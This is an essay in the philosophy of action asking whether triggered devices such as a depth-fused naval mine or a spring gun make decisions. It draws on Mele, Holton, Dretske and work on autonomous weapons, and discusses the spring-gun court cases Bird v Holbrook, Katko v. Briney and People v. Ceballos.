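# Does a depth-fused naval mine make a decision? What counts as a decision in autonomous systems

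## The question and six tests for a decision

A naval mine is an explosive charge that a crew leaves in the water to damage enemy vessels. A depth-fused mine is about as simple as such a weapon could be. Its depth fuse sets off the charge when water pressure reaches a value that someone set before dropping the mine, so the mine explodes once it sinks to the corresponding depth. In this report, a triggered device is anything built to do one thing when one condition holds.

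The mine raises a question in the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something on purpose. The crew chose the depth at which the mine explodes, but no person chose the moment, which depends on how fast the mine sinks. Either the mine chose the moment or nobody did. Both answers are uncomfortable, because the first credits a pressure switch with a choice and the second seems to leave a possibly lethal explosion with no one's decision behind it.

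Part of the discomfort comes from treating three questions as one. Does a decision occur when the mine goes off? If so, is it the mine's, the crew's or the designer's? And is it the kind of decision that matters morally, for which somebody deserves blame?

The tests can give different answers for the same case. Haider (2012), in *Machines Do Not Think!*, a short article on unmanned aircraft, uses the example of car navigation. The driver enters an address and the system works out the shortest or most economical route, then works out another if the driver takes a wrong turn or meets a traffic jam. The system clearly makes some sort of selection without human involvement. It is much less clear whether that selection belongs to the system or to the driver who asked for the shortest route, and few people would consider it morally important. Conversely, a rockfall can kill a climber without anyone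 or anything having made a decision.

The answer also depends on what "decision" means. People use the word in a full sense, which comes from the philosophy of action, and a functional sense, which comes from engineering.

### The full sense: settling what to do

In the full sense, an agent makes a decision when it settles an open question about what to do by forming an intention. Alfred Mele, a philosopher at Florida State University, has developed this idea since his article "Deciding to Act" (2000). Mele (2003), in *Deciding*, defends the view that deciding is a momentary mental act of forming an intention. Deliberation is separate and may go on for weeks beforehand. Mele, in *Free Will and Science* (2011), calls deciding "executive assent to a first-person plan of action". Deciding what to do also differs from deciding *that* something is true, which ends in a belief and leaves open what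 to do about it.

On this account, people decide much less often than they act. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, describes arriving at his office and unlocking the door. He unlocked it intentionally, but the intention arose without a decision because he was never uncertain about what to do. In the earlier version of the example, a man called Al might hear a fight inside his office. He may then stop to consider whether to unlock the door or walk away. If he unlocks it after that, he has decided to, although his hand makes the same movement as it would have without a decision.

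Uncertainty here means a state of mind, and a thing can lack certainty without being in that state. Mele's example is a rock, which is neither certain nor uncertain about anything. Likewise, the fact that nobody knows in advance exactly when the mine will explode doesn't show that the mine itself is uncertain about the timing.

An action set off by a trigger can still be an agent's doing. Mele and Thomas Nadelhoffer gave 202 people a story about Filomena, a driver who presses the accelerator when a red light turns green, and about 97 per cent agreed that she pressed it intentionally. Mele also discusses laboratory studies in which people press a button as soon as they hear a signal. In one, their muscles began to move an average of 231 milliseconds after the signal. On one reading, which Mele mentions without committing himself to it, these people form no new intention when the signal sounds.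 They formed a conditional intention earlier, to press whenever they hear the signal, and the signal releases the movement. If this reading is right, a person can act at a moment she did not choose, having done all her deciding beforehand. Unlike a sinking mine, though, she still holds the intention when the signal comes and could drop it, which looks like an important difference.

Richard Holton's *The Act of Choice* separates four steps: deliberating, judging that some action is best, deciding to do it, and doing it. The third step seems unnecessary, because if the judgement settles the matter, the intention could follow automatically. Holton quotes Thomas Hobbes, who pictured a man as a pair of scales, with the objects of his desires as the weights. The weights tip the scales without any further act of choosing.

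Holton answers that people often never reach the judgement, because several options look good, time is short, and they cannot work out which is best. For him, choice is the capacity to form an intention anyway. The published abstract of *The Act of Choice* gives choice three features: it is an action, the agent's prior beliefs and desires do not determine it, and once the question of what to do has come up, a person typically has to choose in order to act and does act after choosing. Holton thinks all this is compatible with determinism, since something other than beliefs and desires may determine the choice. So the mine's deterministic workings are not enough to show that it makes no decision.

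Sometimes a person has no reason to take one option over another. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call taking one anyway "picking" in their paper "Picking and Choosing", and distinguish it from choosing. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition: people choose when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans has no such differences in preference, and so picks. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from tossing a coin and from acting on a hunch, and argues that it is as legitimate as choosing in the right circumstances, though it needs a different kind of justification.

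Holton wants to keep choice distinct from picking. His evidence is that experienced firefighters and neonatal nurses often choose well without having formed any belief about which course is best. They are responding to something, even if they can't say what, whereas the soup shopper isn't. But the shopper still seems to make a decision by Mele's definition, provided that she was briefly unsettled about which can to take and then formed an intention to take a particular one. If so, a decision in the full sense does not need a reason that favours one option over its rivals, and the lack of any reason for the exact second of an explosion would not by itself show that nobody decided on that second.

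Philosophers disagree about whether deciding is something people actively do. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, lists Harry Frankfurt, John Searle and several others as agreeing with Mele that it is. On the other side, Shepherd places Galen Strawson, who calls most decisions a "distinctively rational reflex", and Wayne Wu, who is open to treating them as the automatic end of a stretch of deliberation. Shepherd takes this worry seriously because people normally control an action by matching it to an intention they already have. Before a decision, the only relevant intention is usually to decide *what* to do, which gives no guidance about which option to choose. Shepherd's example is the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot with six seconds on the clock and decided not to take it. Until he decided, he had no definite plan for the decision to match.

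Shepherd replies that control comes from the skill and attention with which a person deliberates, and extends through them to the moment of deciding. The dispute matters for machines because, if Strawson is right, the final step in a human decision is about as passive as the closing of a switch. The difference between a person and a mine would then have to lie in what leads up to that step.

### The functional sense: selecting an output

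In the functional sense, a decision is the selection of one output among several according to input and a rule, whether or not the system has a mind. Theorists of rational choice describe people's decisions in a similar way. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose model Shepherd discusses, represent the decision that an agent is disposed to make as a function from available alternatives to choices. The agent's motivating reasons and a relation that weighs them determine an order of preference, which determines the choice. Dietrich and List are modelling agents with psychological states, but a function is only a mapping, which a computer can carry out as well as a brain can.

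In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, written for the US Navy at CNA, its federally funded research centre, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) compiled 565 questions for developers and commanders to ask about autonomous systems. They accept that machines can select among courses of action using preset parameters, but deny that a machine can hold authority or bear responsibility. On their account of the law, both stay with the people who design, build or operate it. They therefore reworded their research question from "ceding decision-making authority" to "transferring decision-making capabilities". They admit that they found it hard to keep human attributes out of their descriptions, partly because many of the scientists and engineers they dealt with naturally used such language.

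Stumborg and colleagues write that a system can make a decision, even one that bears on the laws of war, so long as it does not act without human approval. They also write that this approval means the human has made the decision and the machine was only an aid. These claims contradict each other unless "decision" has two senses, with the machine selecting an option (functional) and the officer settling what to do (full). This account doesn't cover the depth-fused mine, because nobody approves anything between the trigger and the blast. For cases where a commander hands over a capability and can no longer step in, Stumborg and colleagues appeal to accountability, saying that the commander took the risk and answers for the result.

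Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, holds that present and near-future autonomous systems are not properly agents and do not make decisions or carry out actions in any meaningful way (Wood 2026). In Wood's view, they execute processes, some more or less deterministic and others guided by a probabilistic model, and the results are "action-outputs". Wood warns that the paper sometimes lapses into the language of agency, and asks readers to translate it back. For example, a few pages later the paper uses "decide", in quotation marks, for a thermostat lowering the temperature.

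Wood's article assumes this without arguing for it, cites others in support, and goes on to argue about human control. It also knowingly departs from usage in computer science, where the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines that field as the study and construction of agents that do the right thing. So the article gives no independent reason to think that executing a process and making a decision exclude each other. In the functional sense they clearly don't, because a process that takes in readings and yields one of several outputs is a selection. Wood's claim does have force when "decision" is meant in the full sense, since such a process need not involve an open question or an intention.

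Wood and the CNA researchers agree that responsibility stays with people, and differ largely over vocabulary. Lundgren and Wood (2026) later argued in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the quality of a definition depends on what it is for. A geneticist and a hunter will define a yellow Labrador differently, and both can be right. By that standard, an engineer who wants to know whether a system picks the correct output needs the functional sense of "decision", while someone who wants to know whom to blame needs the full one. Switching senses partway through an argument leads to errors, such as starting from the remark that the mine "decides" when to explode and concluding that the crew did not decide.

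### The six tests

Several abilities lie between merely selecting an option and having a settled intention, and a thing can have some without others. Six tests distinguish these abilities, and each applies equally to a device, an animal or a person.

- *Alternatives*: could the output have differed? A drinks machine can deliver tea or coffee depending on the button, whereas a tile that slides off a roof can only fall.
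- *Discrimination*: does it tell relevant cases apart? A smoke alarm that sounds for burnt toast exactly as it does for a burning house fails to separate the two cases its owner cares about.
- *Goal*: is there an end that it pursues? A dog that finds its way round a fence to reach a ball is after something, and the ball that rolled there was not.
- *Weighing*: does it balance considerations against each other? Someone buying a coat may accept a higher price for a warmer lining, up to a point.
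- *Adaptation*: would it behave differently if its output had other effects? A hotel guest who learns that the lift button does nothing stops pressing it and takes the stairs.
- *Answerability*: can somebody ask it for its reasons and hold it to them? A teacher who fails an essay owes the pupil an explanation, and a bad explanation is grounds for changing the mark.

Theorists disagree about which of these a decision needs. Almost all require alternatives, but they mean different things by the word. McGinn, in *Action as Selection*, holds that choice requires alternatives "known to the agent". The drinks machine has two outputs but knows of neither, so it passes an engineer's version of the test and fails McGinn's.

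Whether a decision requires weighing is more contested. If picking a soup can counts as deciding, then someone can decide which can to take without weighing. Holton's nurses are an intermediate case, since they respond to features of the baby's condition without ranking the options. Shepherd sets a much higher bar for deliberation. Drawing on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, he requires that a deliberating system be able to call up representations without a prompt from its surroundings and use them to pursue a goal. A system that adds up sensor readings weighs them in a thin sense, but it may never represent anything its sensors are not detecting at that moment.

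A system passes the adaptation test if its behaviour depends on what *its own outputs* bring about. This is easy to confuse with adapting to its surroundings, which a system could do very well and still fail the test. Haider cites a US National Institute of Standards and Technology definition under which a fully autonomous system adapts to operational and environmental conditions. Car navigation does that when it routes a driver around a traffic jam. To pass the test, its advice would also have to change if that advice started to cause the jams.

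Answerability is the most troublesome test, because people are not especially good at it. Holton discusses experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people faced with a set of identical objects tended to judge the right-most one the best. Holton's reading is that they had a brute tendency to choose the one on the right, then inferred that it must be the best because they had chosen it. If so, the reason they would have given did not produce the choice. Answerability therefore can't require an accurate report of what caused a decision. It is better understood to mean that other people may demand reasons from the person, who has to live with the answer. On the CNA researchers' account, no machine can pass this test, whatever it can do, because they rule out accountability for machines from the start. Requiring answerability for *every* decision would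 settle the question about machines by definition, and Lundgren and Wood warn against definitions that prejudge the debate they are meant to serve.

Passing most of the tests doesn't guarantee a decision in the full sense either. Mele, unlocking his office door, passes five of the six. He could have walked on, he can tell his own door from his neighbour's, and he wants to get in. If the key stopped working he would try something else, and if a colleague asked why he was unlocking the door he could explain. He fails only the weighing test, which the soup shopper also fails. Yet on Mele's account she decides and he doesn't. The difference is that she was unsettled, however briefly, about what to do, and none of the six tests covers that directly.

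## A mine that explodes at a set depth

As an object sinks, the pressure on it rises steadily because there is more water above it. A depth fuse uses this pressure to work a switch. A movable part such as a piston faces the sea on one side, and a spring presses against it from the other. Near the surface, the spring holds the piston in place. Further down, the water pushes harder than the spring, moves the piston and releases the firing mechanism. The crew sets the depth before dropping the charge by adjusting how much force the release needs.

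Water adds to the air pressure an amount equal to the water's density times the strength of gravity times the depth. At 30 metres in sea water this is 1025 × 9.81 × 30, or about 302,000 pascals, roughly three times normal air pressure. It pushes on a ten-square-centimetre piston with a force of about 302 newtons, about the weight of 31 kilograms. A crew that wants an explosion at 30 metres sets the fuse to release at that force.

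How long the charge takes to reach the set depth depends on how fast it sinks. At 4 metres per second it takes 7.5 seconds, and at 2 metres per second it takes 15. The fuse doesn't measure time, so the crew sets the condition under which the charge explodes but not the moment when it does.

Most naval mines stay where a crew has laid them until a ship touches them or comes close. Depth charges, which ships and aircraft drop on submarines, typically explode at a preset depth. The two weapons are related. Around the start of the First World War, the Royal Navy fitted a standard mine with a pressure-operated firing device preset for 45 feet (14 metres), for ships to drop from a platform at the stern. The depth-fused mine in this example is a charge of that kind. It can't detect ships, so it explodes at its set depth whether or not one is near.

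Someone who sets a clock fuse for ten seconds fixes both the condition for the explosion and its time, because the condition is that ten seconds have passed. The depth then depends on how fast the charge sinks. At 2 to 4 metres per second, it will explode between 20 and 40 metres down. Squid, a British mortar that threw depth charges ahead of the ship, used clockwork fuses.

### The case that the mine decides

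The best argument for calling the explosion the mine's decision starts with the timing. The mine's state, specifically the position of its piston, determines when it fires. No person determines the moment, and the crew could not predict it to the second. The timing also depends on circumstances, since the mine would have fired later if it had sunk more slowly.

Some recent work on causation seems to support this case. Planer and Pain (2024), in *Expanding the causal menu*, ask why people say that striking a match caused a fire and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. They answer that the match went from unstruck to struck just before the fire started, while the oxygen was there all along. They call the striking the actual difference maker and the oxygen a potential one. In the seconds before the mine explodes, the pressure on the piston changes but the crew's setting does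 not. By this method, something happening at the mine made it explode when it did, and the crew's setting was a potential difference maker, like the oxygen.

But the result depends on what one compares. Suppose a ship drops two identical charges, one set for 30 metres and the other for 60, and someone asks why they exploded at different depths. The setting is now the difference maker, because it is what differs between them. Planer and Pain accept that people's interests determine which change they want explained, but hold that which causes varied is then an objective matter. So the pressure is no more the true cause of the explosion than the setting is. It is also slightly inaccurate to attribute the pressure to the mine, since it belongs to the surrounding water.

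People have a good deal of control over when a depth charge explodes, although they don't choose the exact second. A ship has to get clear of its own depth charges, and a deeper setting gives it more time. In the First World War, slow British ships could safely drop the full-sized charge if they set it for more than 100 feet (30 metres) and kept up a speed of ten knots. A charge of that type sank at 2.1 to 3 metres per second, so it took 10 to 14 seconds to reach 30 metres, during which the ship would move 50 to 75 metres away. Late in 1940 the Royal Navy added cast-iron weights that raised the sinking speed to about 5 metres per second, so a charge with the same setting would explode after about six seconds.

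The claim that the mine "selects its moment" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the exact second of the explosion depends on what happens to the mine, which is true. Or it may mean that the mine had several moments available and chose one. The argument from timing establishes only the first meaning, so it doesn't show that the mine made a selection.

In his experiments on the timing of voluntary movement, Benjamin Libet asked people to lift a finger whenever they chose. Slors (2019) explains in *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious Volition* that these people had no reason to move at one time rather than another, and that many philosophers think such choices are too groundless to tell us much about free will. Libet also found that brain activity built up before people were conscious of any intention to move, so it is disputed whether the conscious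 intention started the movement. Still, the instructions left each person to select a moment. The crew's setting leaves no such selection to the mine, and is more like an instruction to lift a finger when a light comes on.

The word "moment" is also ambiguous. The crew chose the moment when the mine would be 30 metres down. That turned out to be 17 seconds past 10.42, although they did not choose that clock time. Similarly, a train passenger who asks her neighbour to wake her at York has chosen when to wake up, even if she doesn't know what time the train arrives.

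If the argument from timing were sound, it would also show that a charge with a clock fuse decides how deep to explode, since that depth depends on how fast the charge sinks and no person chose it. Yet hardly anyone would say so, because the depth is just where the charge happens to be when the time runs out. In the same way, the second at which the depth-fused mine explodes is just when it happens to reach 30 metres.

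### Mousetraps, sugar lumps and malfunction

Many other things respond to conditions. A mousetrap snaps shut when a mouse disturbs the bait, at a time nobody chose. A sugar lump in a cup of tea falls apart when enough of it has dissolved. The lump's own state determines when this happens, not a person, and it would have happened later in cooler tea. If such facts make the mine a decision-maker, they make the sugar lump one too, which is a good reason to think they are not enough to show that something makes a decision.

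Philosophers call properties like solubility dispositions. *Representing dispositions*, which sets out a formal way to describe them, distinguishes a disposition from its trigger and from the process that follows. For example, a glass is fragile, someone drops it, and it breaks. The mine, the trap and the sugar lump all fit this pattern. Some dispositions, like the one behind the knee-jerk reflex, can be triggered many times, and others only once. The mine's can be triggered only once, but that isn't why the mine makes no decision, since the knee-jerk reflex is repeatable and isn't a decision either.

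A more promising difference is that the mine has a function and can fail to perform it. If its piston corrodes and sticks, the mine is a dud, and if its spring is too weak, the mine explodes early. Sugar that dissolves slowly hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps a sugar lump made for tea would be defective if it stayed whole, but a natural salt crystal dissolves in a stream in much the same way and has no function.

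Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who wrote about how physical states can carry meaning, emphasized this possibility of error. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) explains his distinction between indicating and representing. One thing indicates another only if the two reliably go together, so an indicator, strictly speaking, is never wrong. A representation can be wrong because it has the *function* of indicating something and may fail to do so. Someone could argue that the piston's position represents the depth, since engineers gave it the job of tracking depth. It would be wrong in a freshwater lake, where the water is less dense and a fuse set for 30 metres of sea water would release about 75 centimetres too deep. But Dretske counts a state as a belief only if it acquired its function through the system's own learning, and a fuse does not learn.

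Even if the piston does represent depth, that doesn't amount to a decision. Bathroom scales have the function of showing a person's weight and can get it wrong, but they don't decide anything. Mousetraps and hearts can malfunction too. Designed function therefore distinguishes the mine from the salt crystal, but not from many other things that nobody regards as making decisions. The mine's function also comes from people, since a fuse that releases at 10 metres has gone wrong only because somebody wanted it to release at 30.

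### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske also distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes, which helps separate what the crew contributed from what the water did. A triggering cause sets a process off, and a structuring cause is the reason that trigger has that effect. In the abstract of *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor to move, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

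In another of Dretske's examples, a terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and the bomb explodes when the general turns the key. Turning the key is the triggering cause, but it would normally just have started the engine. It caused an explosion this time because the terrorist had wired the bomb to the ignition. The general, who didn't know about the bomb, determined when it exploded but did not decide that it should.

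The mine has the same structure. Reaching 30 metres triggers the explosion, and the crew's setting explains why it happens at 30 metres rather than 20 or 60. Elisabeth Pacherie draws this distinction for human action in *Metaphysical worries*. Triggering causes explain why a movement happens at a certain time, and structuring causes explain why, in such circumstances, it is a movement of this kind. On this account, neither the mine nor anyone else chose the moment of the explosion, which is unsurprising because the event that triggers an explosion need not be anyone's choice.

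Accounts differ slightly over what a structuring cause is. Ludwig takes it to be what a person did to connect a thermostat to a heater, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* takes it to be the wiring itself. If the wiring counts, then the tension of the spring inside the mine is one of the structuring causes of the explosion. That is at most weak support for the view that the mine decides, because the spring has that tension only because the crew adjusted it. *Mental Causation* adds that most designed artefacts have these two levels of cause, so having them doesn't make the mine special.

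Dretske mainly wanted to explain how people's reasons can affect what they do, even though events in the brain trigger their movements. He proposed that reasons are structuring causes, which explain why a brain state came to produce a particular movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reports critics' objection that a person's brain has already been structured by the time she raises her hand in class, whereas people normally suppose that her reasons matter when she raises it.

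Ludwig makes the point with an imaginary person who came into existence exactly five minutes ago. If she opened a window, we would say she did it because she wanted fresh air, even though she has no history of learning. This looks like a strong objection to Dretske's account of people, but not to the account of the mine. The woman has her own reason for opening the window, whereas the only reasons behind the mine's explosion are its crew's. If a depth-fused mine had come together by chance five minutes ago, it would still explode at 30 metres, and its spring would explain how, but the explosion would have no purpose because there was never a crew.

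Ludwig's other main objection is that one belief can lead to many different responses. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. By contrast, once the water has pushed the piston far enough, the mine explodes, and nothing else in the mine could make the same piston position lead to a different response.

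### Whether determinism disqualifies the mine

Given its construction, its setting and the pressure, the mine had to explode. If determinism is true, people's actions are fixed in the same way, because the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) states that actions that result from reasoning are as determined as any other behaviour, because the reasoning is determined too. Anyone who says the mine can't decide because its behaviour was determined has to be ready to say the same of the captain who ordered the attack.

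Looking inside the mine doesn't settle the question either. It contains a piston and a spring, and nothing that looks like a decider, but a close look at a human action also turns up a cluster of causes and effects in which it is hard to find the agent. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related comparison with a vending machine, which responds to a coin's physical make-up and would accept a good counterfeit, because the coin's origin makes no difference to the mechanism. The worry is that people's brains also respond only to the physical character of what reaches them. If so, responding only to physical pressure can't be what sets the fuse apart from a person.

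Removing determinism from the mine would not make it a decision-maker, even if some philosophers are right that free will requires an outcome that earlier events leave open. Suppose the mine's designers added a speck of radioactive material whose decay delayed the explosion by a random number of seconds. Physicists generally hold that nothing determines when a given atom decays, so the timing of the explosion would be undetermined. This would make the mine less reliable, but it would be no closer to deciding when to explode.

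Another version of the objection holds that the crew's earlier act leaves nothing for the mine to cause. Mele answers a similar argument, that people's intentions can't cause their movements because unconscious brain events cause the intentions. By that reasoning, a burning fuse couldn't cause a firecracker to explode, because someone lit the fuse. But the lighting and the burning are both causes, and the firecracker wouldn't have exploded if the fuse had gone out early. The release of the piston is a cause of the mine's explosion in the same way. Having an earlier cause doesn't stop something from being a decision, but the piston's release isn't a decision just because the explosion depended on it, or the burning of every fuse would be one too.

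*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* proposes a second kind of explanation in place of determinism. An action has natural causes, like everything else, but it can also be explained by the reasons the agent adduced for it. An insect's behaviour has only the causal kind of explanation. This account seems more accurate. An explosion at 30 metres can also be explained by reasons, perhaps that the crew thought a submarine was there, but the mine adduced none of them. The paper acknowledges that, under its proposal, agents may turn out not to be responsible for what they do, if responsibility means that they could have done something else.

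Another approach looks at how an act begins. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) requires that the start of an act depend on processes particular to the agent, and not only on an external trigger. Read loosely, the mine meets this condition, since its firing depends on its spring as well as on the water. The sugar lump meets it too, because how fast it dissolves depends on how tightly its grains are packed. The condition excludes them only if the agent must contribute more than a fixed property waiting for a trigger. The model does require more, namely a higher-level process within the system that sets off the act. It also requires goals, but according to the paper, it is not yet clear how a system would determine meaningful goals internally. That is what one would most want to know when comparing a person with a mine.

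### The six tests

The mine makes no decision in the full sense, because it never has an open question about what to do. It comes closer to making one in the functional sense, and the six tests help show how close.

The mine barely passes the *alternatives* test. The political scientist Frank Sauer argues that a simple mine has only two states, which for this one are exploded and not exploded. Its output could have differed, because a mine set for 30 metres would sink to the bottom in 20 metres of water without exploding. That is enough for an engineer who counts firing and not firing as two outputs, but not for McGinn, because the mine is aware of neither.

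A good depth fuse *discriminates* quite well between 25 and 30 metres, but it can't distinguish a submarine from empty water, which matters more to the crew. In the First World War the Royal Navy fired 16,451 depth charges, which sank 38 submarines and helped to sink or damage about 140 more. Many of the other charges must have had fuses that worked perfectly, setting them off at exactly the set depth, but with no submarine close enough to sink.

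The mine has a function but pursues no *goal*. If it caught on a ledge at 20 metres, it would stay there and do nothing to reach 30. Only the crew has the goal of damaging a submarine.

The crew, rather than the mine, did the *weighing* that this test requires. They did it when they chose the setting, for instance by weighing the depth at which they expected to find the submarine against the time their own ship needed to get away. The word could mislead because the mine contains a balance, with the water pushing one way and the spring the other. That balance resembles Hobbes's picture of a man as a pair of scales, but the force of the spring is not a consideration against exploding.

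The mine fails the *adaptation* test completely. It would explode at the same depth even if a friendly submarine were alongside, or if explosions had no effect on submarines. It can explode only once, so it cannot do better next time. The people who set such charges can adapt. Early in the Pacific war, Japanese crews set their depth charges too shallow because they did not know how deep the newer American submarines could dive. In June 1943 Andrew May, a US congressman, revealed the mistake at a press conference, and the press reported it. The Japanese navy then began to set its charges for an average of 246 feet (75 metres), though the fuses still responded to pressure in the same way. Charles Lockwood, who commanded the American submarines in the Pacific, later estimated that May's remark had led to the loss of as many as ten submarines and 800 lives.

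That leaves *answerability*. The mine cannot explain why it exploded at 30 metres, and an engineer who takes it apart will learn only how it did so. The crew can explain why they chose that depth, though they may have chosen wrongly, as the Japanese crews did.

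## A spring gun: whether the person who sets the device has already decided

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to shoot whoever opens a door or touches a wire. Like the depth-fused mine, it does one thing when one condition holds, at a moment nobody chose. Unlike the mine, which responds to water pressure, it responds to what a person does, and that person may be a burglar or a firefighter. Courts have had to determine who is responsible for the shot, which has brought them close to saying who decided on it.

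### Three judgments

In the 1820s, a man named Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth at least £20, he set a spring gun there, with wires across several paths about 15 inches (38 centimetres) above the ground. Nineteen-year-old Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl and set off the gun, which wounded him severely above the knee. According to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students, Holbrook had put up no notice. The Court of Common Pleas found for Bird in *Bird v Holbrook* on 9 May 1828. One of the judges, Burrough, pointed out that if Holbrook had been there, he could not lawfully even have detained Bird, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

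The lack of a notice mattered because an English court had held in *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820) that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue when he accidentally stepped on a wire. He had been warned, but he decided only to walk in the wood, so it is hard to defend the ruling by saying that he made the decision himself. The ruling caused a public outcry, and seven years later Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to cause grievous injury, except inside a house at night to protect it.

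The best-known American case concerns an empty farmhouse in Iowa. Bertha Briney inherited it in 1957, and over the next ten years intruders broke its windows and stole household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded it up and posted signs, but the break-ins continued. On 11 June 1967 they fixed a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the barrel towards the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, broke in to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he began to open the bedroom door, the gun blew away much of his lower leg, including part of the shin bone.

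In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld a jury's award to Katko of $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The court reasoned that the law does not let an owner shoot a petty thief in person just to protect property, so he may not do it with a device either. It quoted an earlier US Supreme Court ruling that the injury an owner causes with a spring gun is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it".

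Judge Larson, the only dissenter, thought the jury should have had to decide whether the Brineys meant to injure an intruder or only to frighten one, since Edward had testified that he thought the lowered gun would only scare people. Larson and the majority disagreed about the Brineys' state of mind when they set the gun. Neither asked what the couple had in mind on the night it went off, when they may well have been asleep.

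Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. Someone stole tools from his home in March 1970, and in May he found that someone had tried to force the garage lock. The next day he mounted a loaded pistol inside the garage, wired to fire if one of the doors opened several inches. Two days later, while he was out, an unarmed sixteen-year-old named Stephen removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door open. The pistol fired and hit him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the trial judge put him on probation.

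On appeal, Ceballos reversed Burrough's principle, arguing that because he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home, he was entitled to do so indirectly. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), all seven judges of the Supreme Court of California rejected this argument. They held that shooting would not have been justified even if he had been there, because the burglary of an empty building threatened nobody's life.

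They also refused to bring into criminal law a rule from earlier cases that excused the setter if the intruder turned out to be someone he could lawfully have shot. Under that rule, they said, "liability depends upon fortuitous results". If two neighbours set identical guns for identical reasons, and one gun hits an armed murderer while the other hits a child, the rule would excuse the first neighbour and convict the second, although they had made the same decision. Iowa's present law avoids this problem. Under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2026), anyone who sets a gun or trap for a person to spring commits an offence if the device can cause serious injury, even if it never goes off.

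So far, the law appears to treat the setter as if he had stood in the room and fired. But the California judges also condemned spring guns for a reason that fits this view less well. A person who is present may realize that there is no need to shoot, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars.

This limits the setter's defences. Someone who shoots an intruder in person may be excused if he reasonably but wrongly believed that the intruder was dangerous. The Supreme Court of California explained that, even under the more lenient rule of the civil courts, someone who sets a device escapes liability only if the intruder really was dangerous, because an owner who was present might have realised that he was not. One could add that a mistaken belief about an intruder can excuse only someone who holds it, and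 Ceballos had no belief about Stephen. The law therefore treats the setter as having fired the gun, but not as having judged whether the person he shot was dangerous.

A person who is present may still judge badly. The California judges discussed *Nakashima v. Takase*, in which a café owner who expected a burglary hid inside after dark and shot and killed a burglar without warning. An appeal court held that the killing was justified. The owner behaved rather like a spring gun, but he could have held his fire if a lost child had come in.

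### Conditional intentions

To say that the setter has as good as fired the gun is to attribute a conditional intention to him, like a resolve to press a button whenever a signal sounds. On this view, Edward Briney decided on 11 June that the gun would shoot whoever opened the bedroom door. Katko's pull on the door triggered the shot, but the Brineys' wiring was the structuring cause, and no further decision was needed.

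This seems right about when the setter decided, but the gun does not hold the intention for him. Suppose Edward had repented on 15 July, but a flooded road had kept him from reaching the farmhouse. The gun would still have shot Katko the next night, though nobody still intended it to shoot anyone.

People's intentions also have unstated exceptions. A woman who means to take her umbrella if it rains won't take it if she finds a wasps' nest in it, though she has never thought about wasps. Ceballos told the court that he wanted "something to keep the burglar out of my home", so he meant the gun to fire, roughly, if a burglar was breaking in, but he rigged it to fire if a garage door moved several inches. A neighbour returning a ladder could have moved the door that far without breaking in.

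Wood denies that machines decide anything, but explains how a device can carry out a person's will. Wood calls a system *will-extending* if its users have settled beforehand what they want and understand the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. For example, a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of a map might send an autonomous weapon to do it. In Wood's view, the weapon targets each vehicle there as a result of what the soldier willed.

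A system is *will-offloading* if people let it do their judging. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. Officers may come to trust it more than themselves and approve whatever it recommends. Wood thinks such officers have less control than the soldier whose weapon is out of reach, even though an officer approves every strike. If that is right, having a person present at the last moment adds little control unless that person is actually judging.

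By this account, a spring gun is clearly will-extending. Its owner doesn't consult it for advice, and Edward Briney knew how powerful his shotgun was because he had cleaned and oiled it himself. Wood also considers a soldier whose weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. The soldier sends it at night, when few bulldozers are about, but it hits one anyway. Wood holds that the soldier controlled the weapon throughout, because controlling a weapon doesn't require controlling every outcome. This is a good reason to hold the soldier responsible for the bulldozer driver's death, but it doesn't show that the soldier decided on it, since people are often responsible for things they never decided to do, such as running someone over while reading a text message.

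Wood borrows a distinction that Sean Welsh made in an article for The Conversation. People can control a weapon in the policy loop, where someone makes the rules for firing, or in the firing loop, where someone or something applies them. The Patriot anti-missile system has people in both loops, because it selects targets by rules that people wrote but won't fire until a person presses a button. A mine, like a spring gun, has people only in the policy loop, because nobody has to confirm the explosion or shot and nobody can stop it.

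Wood cares most about control of the policy loop. The California judges object to the firing loop, where nobody could hold back. Welsh would like people in both loops where the pace of battle allows, but accepts less human involvement for weapons such as a ship's gun that has to stop incoming missiles. Ceballos can't appeal to lack of time. A householder at home would have had plenty of time to look at a boy working at a lock with a crowbar, but Ceballos was out, so nobody was in the firing loop.

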